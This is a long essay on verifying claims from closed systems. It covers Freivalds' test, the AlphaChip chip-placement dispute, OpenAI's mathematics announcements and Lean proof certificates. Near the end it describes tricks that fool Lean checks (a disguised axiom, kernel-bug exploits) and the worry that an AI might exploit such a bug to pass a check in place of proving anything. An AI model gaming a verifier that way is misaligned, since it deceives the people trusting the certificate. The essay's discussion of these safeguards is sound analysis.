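Suppose a company keeps even its list of products secret and offers only a service that takes two matrices A and B and returns a matrix C. A user could check C by multiplying A and B themselves, but would then not need the service. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes much less computation.

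The user picks a column r of n random zeros and ones, where n is the number of rows in each matrix. The user then computes Br, multiplies that by A, and compares the result, A(Br), with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about n² steps, so the whole test takes about 3n² steps and never multiplies two full matrices together. If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr always match.

If C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr disagree at least half the time when the user picks each entry of r at random from 0 and 1. Let D = AB − C, which has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr is d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those other terms add up to, at most one of rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 can make the total zero. The user therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of picking a value that makes the total nonzero, which reveals the error.

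For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the service returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), which reveals the error. Two of the four possible columns r detect it. After 20 independent trials, a wrong answer passes every check with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

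The user has to choose r after receiving C, because a dishonest service that knew r could return an incorrect C that passes the test. The test also needs exact arithmetic, since rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when C is correct.

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of program checking. Their checker receives an input and a program that it can run but doesn't need to read. It should almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the program's answer to this particular input is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted checkers to be much faster than any program that solves the problem, partly so that a checker couldn't copy the program's method and its mistakes.

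In one of their examples, a program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. To test a "no" answer, the checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its names, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the program can't tell which one was shuffled and has to guess, so each round catches the error with probability 1/2.

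Some programs, called certifying algorithms, make checking easier by supplying evidence with each answer. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299 is 23, along with the equation 23 = 4 × 299 − 3 × 391. A user can confirm that 23 divides both numbers. By the equation, any number that divides both must also divide 23, so no common divisor is larger than 23.

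These methods let a company hide its program while users confirm every answer they receive, but they don't show how the program works. A service that passed Freivalds' test a thousand times might be using a 48-product method, a 49-product method or the school method. Timing it wouldn't help much, because a slower method can finish first on a larger computer. An outsider can confirm a secret method's operation count only with the list of products or some further proof about the program, and has to run both programs on the same machine to compare its speed with another's.

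### Google's claim about chips

Google's claim about chip design was mainly about quality and speed. A modern chip contains up to several hundred large blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. It also has huge numbers of small standard cells. Designers must decide where to put the macros, and poor placement leads to longer wires, higher power use and a slower chip.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that their system took under six hours to do a job that had taken engineers months, and that its layouts matched or beat human ones in power use, performance and area. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler procedure then places clusters of standard cells. The reward is higher when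 the layout has a lower proxy cost, a quick estimate that combines wire length, density and congestion.

The paper compared the system with human designers and two older methods, RePlAce and simulated annealing. RePlAce is an academic placement program that treats components as electric charges pushing each other apart. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help, but early on it also accepts some harmful ones to avoid getting stuck.

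The *Nature* paper said its code would be available on reasonable request. In January 2022 Google published a repository called Circuit Training, which it described as reproducing the method. Two important parts, the proxy cost calculation and the placement of the cell clusters, came only as a compiled program that users could run but not read. Google kept the designs of its own AI chips (TPUs) secret and released a single test design, a small open-source processor named Ariane with 133 macros. In 2024 it added the weights of a model it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and named the system AlphaChip.

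### What independent tests found

The first serious challenge came from inside Google. In a 2022 study called "Stronger Baselines", several employees reported that properly implemented simulated annealing beat the *Nature* method. They used an internal version of the code and different test designs.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California San Diego, then published an independent test at a conference. They reverse-engineered the two hidden parts, with Google engineers answering their questions, and reached a similar conclusion. Markov (2023), a chip-design researcher, drew on both studies in *The False Dawn*. He complained that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to produce its results and some critical steps of the method. He concluded that Google's system performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

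Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips before it sees the new one. They also said the group had used too little computing power, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies than Google's. They pointed out that the conference paper was invited and had not been peer reviewed.

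Cheng and colleagues responded by rerunning the tests. Their *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, covers three designs in three chip technologies. The designs are Ariane; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros; and MemPoolGroup, which has 324. For each layout, commercial software routed the wires and measured the result. The following figures are for BlackParrot in a 45-nanometre technology. CPU-hours count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, a conversion taken from the *Nature* paper.

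| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 0.31 |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 2.64 |
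| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | – |

The human experts took less than 12 hours per design. AlphaChip did better in some of the other tests. It had a lower proxy cost than simulated annealing for MemPoolGroup in all three technologies, and better overall timing in more than half of the nine cases. But simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six cases and shorter wires in seven. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires of the three in eight cases.

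The BlackParrot figures suggest that Google was partly right about pre-training. It shortened AlphaChip's wires by 31%, so a test without it could seriously underrate the system. Pre-training was also central to the original work. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the preprint behind the *Nature* paper, says that the system gets faster and better as it gains experience with more chips. Still, the San Diego group had some excuse for leaving out pre-training in 2023, because Google had not yet released the scripts for it and its own instructions said that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on Ariane. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip lost to simulated annealing in most of the later tests.

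The rerun weakens the complaint about computing power. The group raised the number of processes collecting training data from 26 to 256, doubled the number of training rounds and tried again when training failed. The *Nature* paper used 512 processes, but Google's own later work indicated that using more only speeds up training. On Google's public Ariane design, the San Diego runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than Google's published 0.787. This is good evidence that the group was using the software correctly. Simulated annealing reached a lower cost, 0.750, on the same design.

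To test a larger chip, the group joined four copies of Google's Ariane design into one with 532 macros. AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch on this chip. With Google's pre-training it succeeded after 189 hours, but simulated annealing found a layout with 12% shorter estimated wires in 10 hours. Another criticism of Google's method was that AlphaChip benefited from starting with information produced by commercial software, which the group had found in 2023 made its wires up to 10% shorter. This criticism became weaker when the advantage disappeared in the new test, which used a different version of Ariane and newer code.

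*Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 to warn readers that the paper's performance claims had been challenged. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal in 2021. The journal did not retract the paper, and in 2024 it published an addendum. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* presents the addendum as a fuller description of the method and its impact. The addendum did not make the TPU designs public.

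The evidence on the public designs goes against the 2021 claim. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the claim by others. Several researchers outside Cheng's group, including Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, have replicated the group's simulated annealing results. Criticism of AlphaChip's efficiency has continued, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that it needs very many training samples.

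Nobody outside Google can say how AlphaChip compares with other methods on the TPU designs. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs and, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, for its Axion processors. This shows that Google's engineers considered the layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that simulated annealing or Cadence's placer would have produced worse ones with the same effort.

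### What a comparison needs

As with the program for packing vans, a checker needs to see everything that could change the result of the comparison.

The baseline is the easiest part of a comparison to get wrong, because researchers have little reason to work hard on the method they hope to beat. Between the two studies, Cheng and colleagues improved their own simulated annealing program by periodically copying the best layouts and dropping the rest, an idea from 1994. On one design, this cut the proxy cost by 26% while using a quarter as many processors. They also found that the *Nature* paper used a version of RePlAce that its developers had retired in January 2021, five months before publication.

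The choice of designs matters too, since AlphaChip did much better against simulated annealing on MemPoolGroup than on BlackParrot. The computing budget also matters, and on BlackParrot, AlphaChip with pre-training used 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing. Even with all of these fixed, AlphaChip's training can succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same machine with the same settings, so a checker needs several runs.

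People also have to agree on what to measure. AlphaChip optimizes for a low proxy cost, but on BlackParrot the human experts had the worst proxy cost yet the second-shortest wires. When the San Diego group ranked 30 of AlphaChip's Ariane layouts by proxy cost and by final timing, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

If Google had published one TPU design with AlphaChip's layout for it, anyone with suitable software could have measured the layout, regardless of how it was produced, and other groups could have tried to beat it. The layout would have been a checkable construction, but it would not have verified the six-hour claim.

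Claims that one matrix multiplication method is faster than another raise the same difficulty. The 48-product method with 204 other operations needs fewer total operations than Strassen's original method once the matrices have 64 rows. Winograd later reduced Strassen's 18 additions and subtractions to 15, and compared with that version, the 48-product method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than a million rows. These totals exclude the time a computer spends moving numbers in and out of memory, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* makes no claim about measured speed.

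The systems that search for such methods are just as hard to compare when one of them is closed. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve, gives its system the same budget as two other open ones. For AlphaEvolve, it can only use published results. Its system matches or beats these on five of nine problems, but that doesn't show which of the two searches more efficiently.

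A list of products, like the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, can be checked without a record of the search that found it. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* reports a method for multiplying 7 by 7 matrices with 245 products, found during a long unattended run. The exact settings, random seeds and running time were not recorded, so the paper makes no claim about how much computation the discovery took. An appendix lists the 245 products, and any reader can expand them to check the method.

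## Results announced before a proof was public

Between October 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI made four claims about mathematics that most people first heard about through something weaker than a proof, such as a social media post, praise from invited experts or reports of a press call. The proofs were already in print or appeared within hours, so the delays themselves did little harm. The episodes differ more in who checked the claim and which part of it remained doubtful afterwards.

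| Episode | Claim | Release of the proof | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems | October 2025 | Years earlier, by other people | Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of problems | True theorems, false claim of discovery |
| First Proof | 14 February 2026 | The same day | The organizers and other specialists | OpenAI first backed six of its ten proofs, then five |
| Unit distance problem | May 2026 | With the announcement | Mathematicians whom OpenAI had invited | The disproof held, and Will Sawin improved it |
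| Navier–Stokes equations | 8 September 2026 | The same day | Lean, then two mathematicians in Shanghai | A proved theorem and an open dispute over credit |

### Ten problems that other people had solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom, a mathematician who runs the main website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

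"Found" can mean either that someone discovered a proof or that they located one already published. A few days earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, had accurately described one of these finds as a literature search that turned up a solution about twenty years old. The later claim was false because it presented the search results as new mathematics.

As with AlphaEvolve's 48 products, checking the mathematics could not have shown that the claim of novelty was false. But if Weil had posted the ten solutions with the claim, readers would have seen at once that they were citations.

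### First Proof

One way to rule out this mistake is to set problems whose solutions nobody has published. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten such problems under the name First Proof. Each was a lemma, a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one, from the mathematicians' own research. AI developers who attempted the problems had to show their work. The organizers had already proved all ten, but they released their proofs only in encrypted form and published the key about a week later.

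First Proof's rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas or prodding the model towards a solution. According to Howlett (2026), *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organizers wanted problems that needed some originality and were about the size they might give a talented graduate student. When they tried the problems on existing models, they got a confident proof of every one, but only the ninth and tenth were correct.

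Even these problems weren't entirely new. A proof nearly identical to that of the ninth problem already existed, and an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, one of the organizers, contained a sketch of a proof for the first. The sketch didn't help much, since the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). The company had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

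Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. The company reported that most of the experts it consulted accepted Aletheia's proofs of six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), though they disagreed about problem 8. Aletheia gave no answer to the other four. Together, the two companies had plausible proofs for eight of the ten problems, including one from Google DeepMind for the problem that OpenAI had got wrong.

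The first round had no formal grading, so these numbers are not official scores. They aren't a fair comparison of the two systems either, because OpenAI gave its model some help. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. The staff also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after hearing from experts. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training, and it solved more problems as the week went on.

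OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Its appendix of prompts is useful but is not a log. It contains patterns and examples meant to simulate what the staff did, so a reader can't tell how much a particular hint contributed to a particular proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked how anyone could separate the human and AI contributions once people were involved. The organizers planned tighter controls for their second round.

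The rejected proof matters more than the exact score. OpenAI had skilled mathematicians, a week to work and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment, yet one of the six proofs it backed was wrong. Howlett reports that experts were soon questioning many other submissions that had looked credible. A model's written proof can be persuasive but wrong, so a developer's confidence in one is only a reason to check it. Aletheia helped by leaving four answers blank, because nobody had to spend days refuting flawed proofs.

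First Proof also settled the denominator in advance. Everyone knew that there were ten problems, and OpenAI published its failures along with its successes.

### The unit distance problem

The next result was much more important. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve.

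A large square grid of n points, with neighbouring points one unit apart, gives nearly 2n pairs at that distance, since each point has four neighbours and every pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid so that one unit equals five steps gives more. Because 5² = 3² + 4², each point now has partners five steps away along each axis and partners three steps one way and four the other, for a total of 12 partners and nearly 6n pairs. Finer grids give still more if the unit, measured in steps, is chosen so that its square is a sum of two squares in many ways.

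Erdős showed that this method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some positive constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any positive ε, the largest possible count is below n^(1+ε) once n is big enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that n points in the plane have at most n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, meaning pairs of points exactly 1 apart. The disproof shows that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Sawin, one of the mathematicians who reviewed the proof, then showed that δ = 0.014 works. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the exponent can't be more than 4/3.

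Nobody can check this result with a single calculation, as we can the counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, although people call it a counterexample too. The conjecture that the result disproves concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. The numbers are also enormous, since n^1.014 overtakes the 6n pairs of the five-step grid only at about 10⁵⁶ points. The disproof is a theorem about an infinite family of arrangements, so somebody has to read the argument to check it.

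Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* outlines the construction. The model built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space, with symmetries that put many pairs of points at the same distance, and then found a way to project it onto the plane. The tools were known, but nobody seems to have tried them on this problem.

### Reviewers chosen by the claimant

Before making the proof public, OpenAI privately asked a group of mathematicians, including Sawin, Daniel Litt and Timothy Gowers, to check it. They confirmed the proof and then wrote a companion paper of individual comments, without the company's direct involvement. Bloom, who had corrected the October claim, contributed to the paper. Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to meriting publication in a top journal.

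The claimant's choice of reviewers matters little when the question is whether the proof is correct, though it is a reasonable concern. These reviewers were well-known specialists who gave their verdict publicly, under their own names. Anyone who doubted them could read the proof, and a mistake would have hurt their reputations. Journal editors also choose referees, who usually stay anonymous and publish no comments.

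Reviewers' comments on the result's importance were mixed, though a company could get flattering ones by asking enthusiasts. Several reviewers noted that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have been richer mathematically than a disproof. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought that the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Most people had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. She also said that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature, and that this would be "professional malpractice" for a human author who knew of them.

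The reviewers knew least about how the model worked. Scientific American reports that no outside expert saw its original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. Reviewers also said that the result would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the model's work, but they could not measure how much the editing had changed. Nor could they learn how many other famous conjectures OpenAI had tried, which matters because even honest reviewers will give only favourable reviews if a company sends them only its successes.

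### What the mathematicians proved about fluids

In September 2026 two teams announced several closely related results within twelve hours, and early reports sometimes confused them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u and pressure p change:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and ∇p is the effect of pressure. On the right, νΔu is the friction within the fluid, whose strength depends on the viscosity ν, and f is any external force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. If ν is zero, there is no friction and these become the Euler equations.

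A solution blows up if the fluid's motion starts smooth but stops being smooth after a finite time, for example because its speed grows without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether this can happen in three dimensions when the fluid has friction. Proving any one of the four statements in its official description would settle the problem. According to statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). According to statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

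| Equations | Outside force | Who | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Paper and Lean files, 7 September |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | Paper and Lean files |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | Paper and Lean files, 8 September |

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University. He and Alpöge, the number theorist at Anthropic who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also published blow-up results for two simpler fluid models. They told people they had a proof for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations but said it was still unverified.

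The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, that sets a resting fluid in motion so that its speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1. The fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded. This result is statement C, and a version of the same construction gives D.

The proof starts from the observation that any flow satisfies the equations if we define the force f as whatever is left over when we insert the flow into them. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while f stays smooth.

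OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. Let τ be the time remaining before the blow-up. The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, while the fluid's speed there grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The core's volume scales as the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Its kinetic energy scales as the volume times the speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h). This goes to zero as τ does, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

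The vortex has to join the calmer fluid outside it in a ring-shaped zone around the core. The join doesn't quite satisfy the equations, and an outside force that corrected it would also become infinite. The proof instead adds two families of small, rapidly oscillating pulses to this zone. The pulses first grow by taking energy from the fluid around them, and friction later damps them. On average, their transport of momentum cancels the part of the force that would become infinite. Further corrections remove what remains, leaving the outside force smooth.

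Some people call the result a loophole because it uses an outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts usually write the problem without one. But Statement C explicitly allows the force, so OpenAI proved what the Clay Institute asked for. The theorem doesn't show that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, and many mathematicians consider that case the more natural question. By late November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a blow-up for that case too.

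### When the proof appeared

Buckmaster posted the papers and Lean files at 11:58 p.m. New York time on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its result the next morning. That day, The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reported that OpenAI had described its proof on a press call but had not published it. At that point, outsiders could check the two mathematicians' work but not OpenAI's.

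The gap between the announcement and the public proof lasted a matter of hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated 8 September, came with a written proof and a Lean formalization. The bibliography of *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) gives the same release date for the 166-page manuscript. The Next Web confirmed that the files were public in a follow-up article, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

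The follow-up also argued that OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize was a sign of doubt that the result met the official criteria. This is weak evidence, since the manuscript's theorem can be compared directly with statement C. The article had also mixed up the two Euler results, attributing the one without an outside force to Alpöge and Buckmaster.

OpenAI's public collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, includes instructions for rebuilding the formal proofs and checking them with a separate tool, Comparator. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check the formal statement itself.

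Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, worked through the written argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) rewrote the construction of the vortex in a more readable form, and in it they claimed "no original mathematical contribution". Part II dealt with the pulses. On 27 November, they gave a self-contained proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). It removes several stages of OpenAI's construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite procedure.

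A simplified proof is especially good evidence, because people have to understand which steps an argument needs in order to shorten it. Lei and Ren's version would also remain valid if OpenAI's formal statement contained a mistake. They did this without access to the model. Repeating the search would be harder, because OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once and spent several million dollars.

### The dispute over credit

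Both sides agree on much of the chronology. Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked for about a year with several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They obtained their Euler proof on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later. They had planned to spend longer on the write-up, but published early when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

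OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. It then ran its new model on all six prize problems that were still open and a few other problems. Separate groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, covering all four official statements. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and the Lean work took another 17 hours.

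Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had reached its method independently. Few people were working on blow-ups driven by a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's effort began only after news of his work had spread. He and Alpöge had also kept their drafts in Codex. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. He said he was not making an accusation.

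He also described tense phone calls on 6 September. He said OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result, leaving out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. He also said that when he threatened to go public, someone asked him why he would ruin his career. OpenAI disputes his description, and no independent account of the calls has appeared.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it had contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement, and it recognized their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. At the press briefing, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used completely different methods. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes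 proof, however, followed a method similar to the pair's.

Both teams could draw on published work, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI copied anything. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy over several years and by 2023 had used it to prove a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rougher outside force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and some had instructions to look for a breakdown with an outside force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

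OpenAI's manuscript seems to have existed in two versions that credit this earlier work differently. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published on 10 September, says that references 6 to 8 are to work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their collaborator Fan Zheng. In another version, references 6 to 8 are to other works, and the section on previous research mentions none of the three mathematicians.

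OpenAI says the rumours influenced it. Even a rumour with no mathematical content is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth a few million dollars of computing. Wood had made a related point about the unit distance problem, where experts had not looked for a counterexample because they believed the conjecture. The rumours could have had this influence even if, as OpenAI states, nobody saw the pair's proofs.

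OpenAI considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped to improve its models. Outsiders can't investigate this without access to the training data, even if the proof is published. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, which might reveal what its staff told the agents but not what the model had learned beforehand. If the pair had published a hash of their proof in August, it could have established the proof's date, but not whether any of the proof reached OpenAI. As a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), researchers don't know whether they can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

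OpenAI's account also shows how much people contributed to a result that news reports credited to autonomous agents. Its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The company disclosed more about its attempts than it had for the unit distance problem, saying that it tried six prize problems and announcing a solution to one. It did not name the other five, and it held back further results that September.

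## Proofs released with Lean certificates

On 1 August 2026, five weeks before it announced the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An unreleased model had found the arguments. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people then turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript, the Lean files and the model's account of how it reached each proof.

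OpenAI withheld the model and the prompts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in a blog post that OpenAI also had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. The cost is unclear too. OpenAI's announcement seems to put the computing cost at roughly $2,000 for all the solutions, while Willison gives that figure for each one.

Outsiders could still check all of the mathematics, either by reading the manuscript or by running Lean. The two checks cover different things.

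### How Lean checks a proof

The following Lean theorem says that there is no largest prime number.

```
theorem no_largest_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
```

In words, for every natural number n there is a prime p that is at least n. The statement ends at `:=`, and the proof follows. This proof just cites a theorem from Mathlib, a common shortcut because the library is so large. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it.

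Lean handles the theorem in five steps.

1. It looks up the definition of each term in the statement, such as `Nat.Prime`, then the definitions that this one uses, and so on down to the basic rules of the language.
2. It reads the statement as a type. In most programming languages, a type tells the computer what kind of object something is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean, the type of a proof is the statement that it proves, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type.
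3. It builds a proof term, which is the whole proof written out as one object. People and AI models usually write short commands called tactics, and Lean turns these into a term. For the theorem above, the term contains a particular number, the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1, along with a proof that it is at least n and a proof that it is prime.
4. The kernel works out the type of the term, one rule at a time, and accepts the proof if this type matches the statement.
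5. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof relies on. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4.

Tactics can contain mistakes without doing harm because, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, the kernel checks the term they produce. The same is true of the model that wrote the tactics, so OpenAI could keep the model private without weakening the check.

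### Placeholders, added axioms and comparator files

The word `sorry` in a Lean file stands for a missing proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof, because Lean accepts it for any statement. Lean also prints a warning and adds an extra entry to the list of axioms. Mathematicians use `sorry` to sketch a long proof before filling in the details, but a finished certificate that still relies on it is not a complete proof.

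An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom and then prove theorems from it. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a disguised version of this in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It found a Lean function for extracting part of a text whose logical definition and compiled program could disagree. Given a request for one character at an absurdly distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original text. The company combined the two answers to prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's last theorem. The proof relied on a command that trusts compiled programs, not on a fault in the kernel. This command added a fourth axiom to the proof's list of axioms, which any user could ask Lean to display.

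A proof's author may also change the meaning of a word somewhere in thousands of lines of code. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to Reservoir, the catalogue of Lean packages, it takes a challenge file, which states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and a solution file, which contains the proof. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file using only those axioms, and runs the kernel on the proof. Lean users such as Rute (2025) recommend that challenge files import only Mathlib. People then have to read only a short file and the Mathlib definitions it mentions.

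The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after they received the report.

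In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short run of such bugs that year, which he attributes to AI models having become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI would exploit a bug instead of writing a proof, but Breitner has never seen one do this without being asked. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. By December a public collection held 36 of them.

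A flaw in Lean's logic would be worse, because it would affect every checker. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed that a logic of the same family can be translated into ordinary set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinities. A contradiction in that logic would thus also produce one in the extended set theory.

### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

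People often say that a prime is a number divisible by 1 and itself, when they mean that it has no other divisors and isn't 1. An AI that translated the sentence literally would omit both conditions.

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p

theorem no_largest_prime' (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ IsPrime p :=
  ⟨n, le_refl n, one_dvd n, dvd_refl n⟩
```

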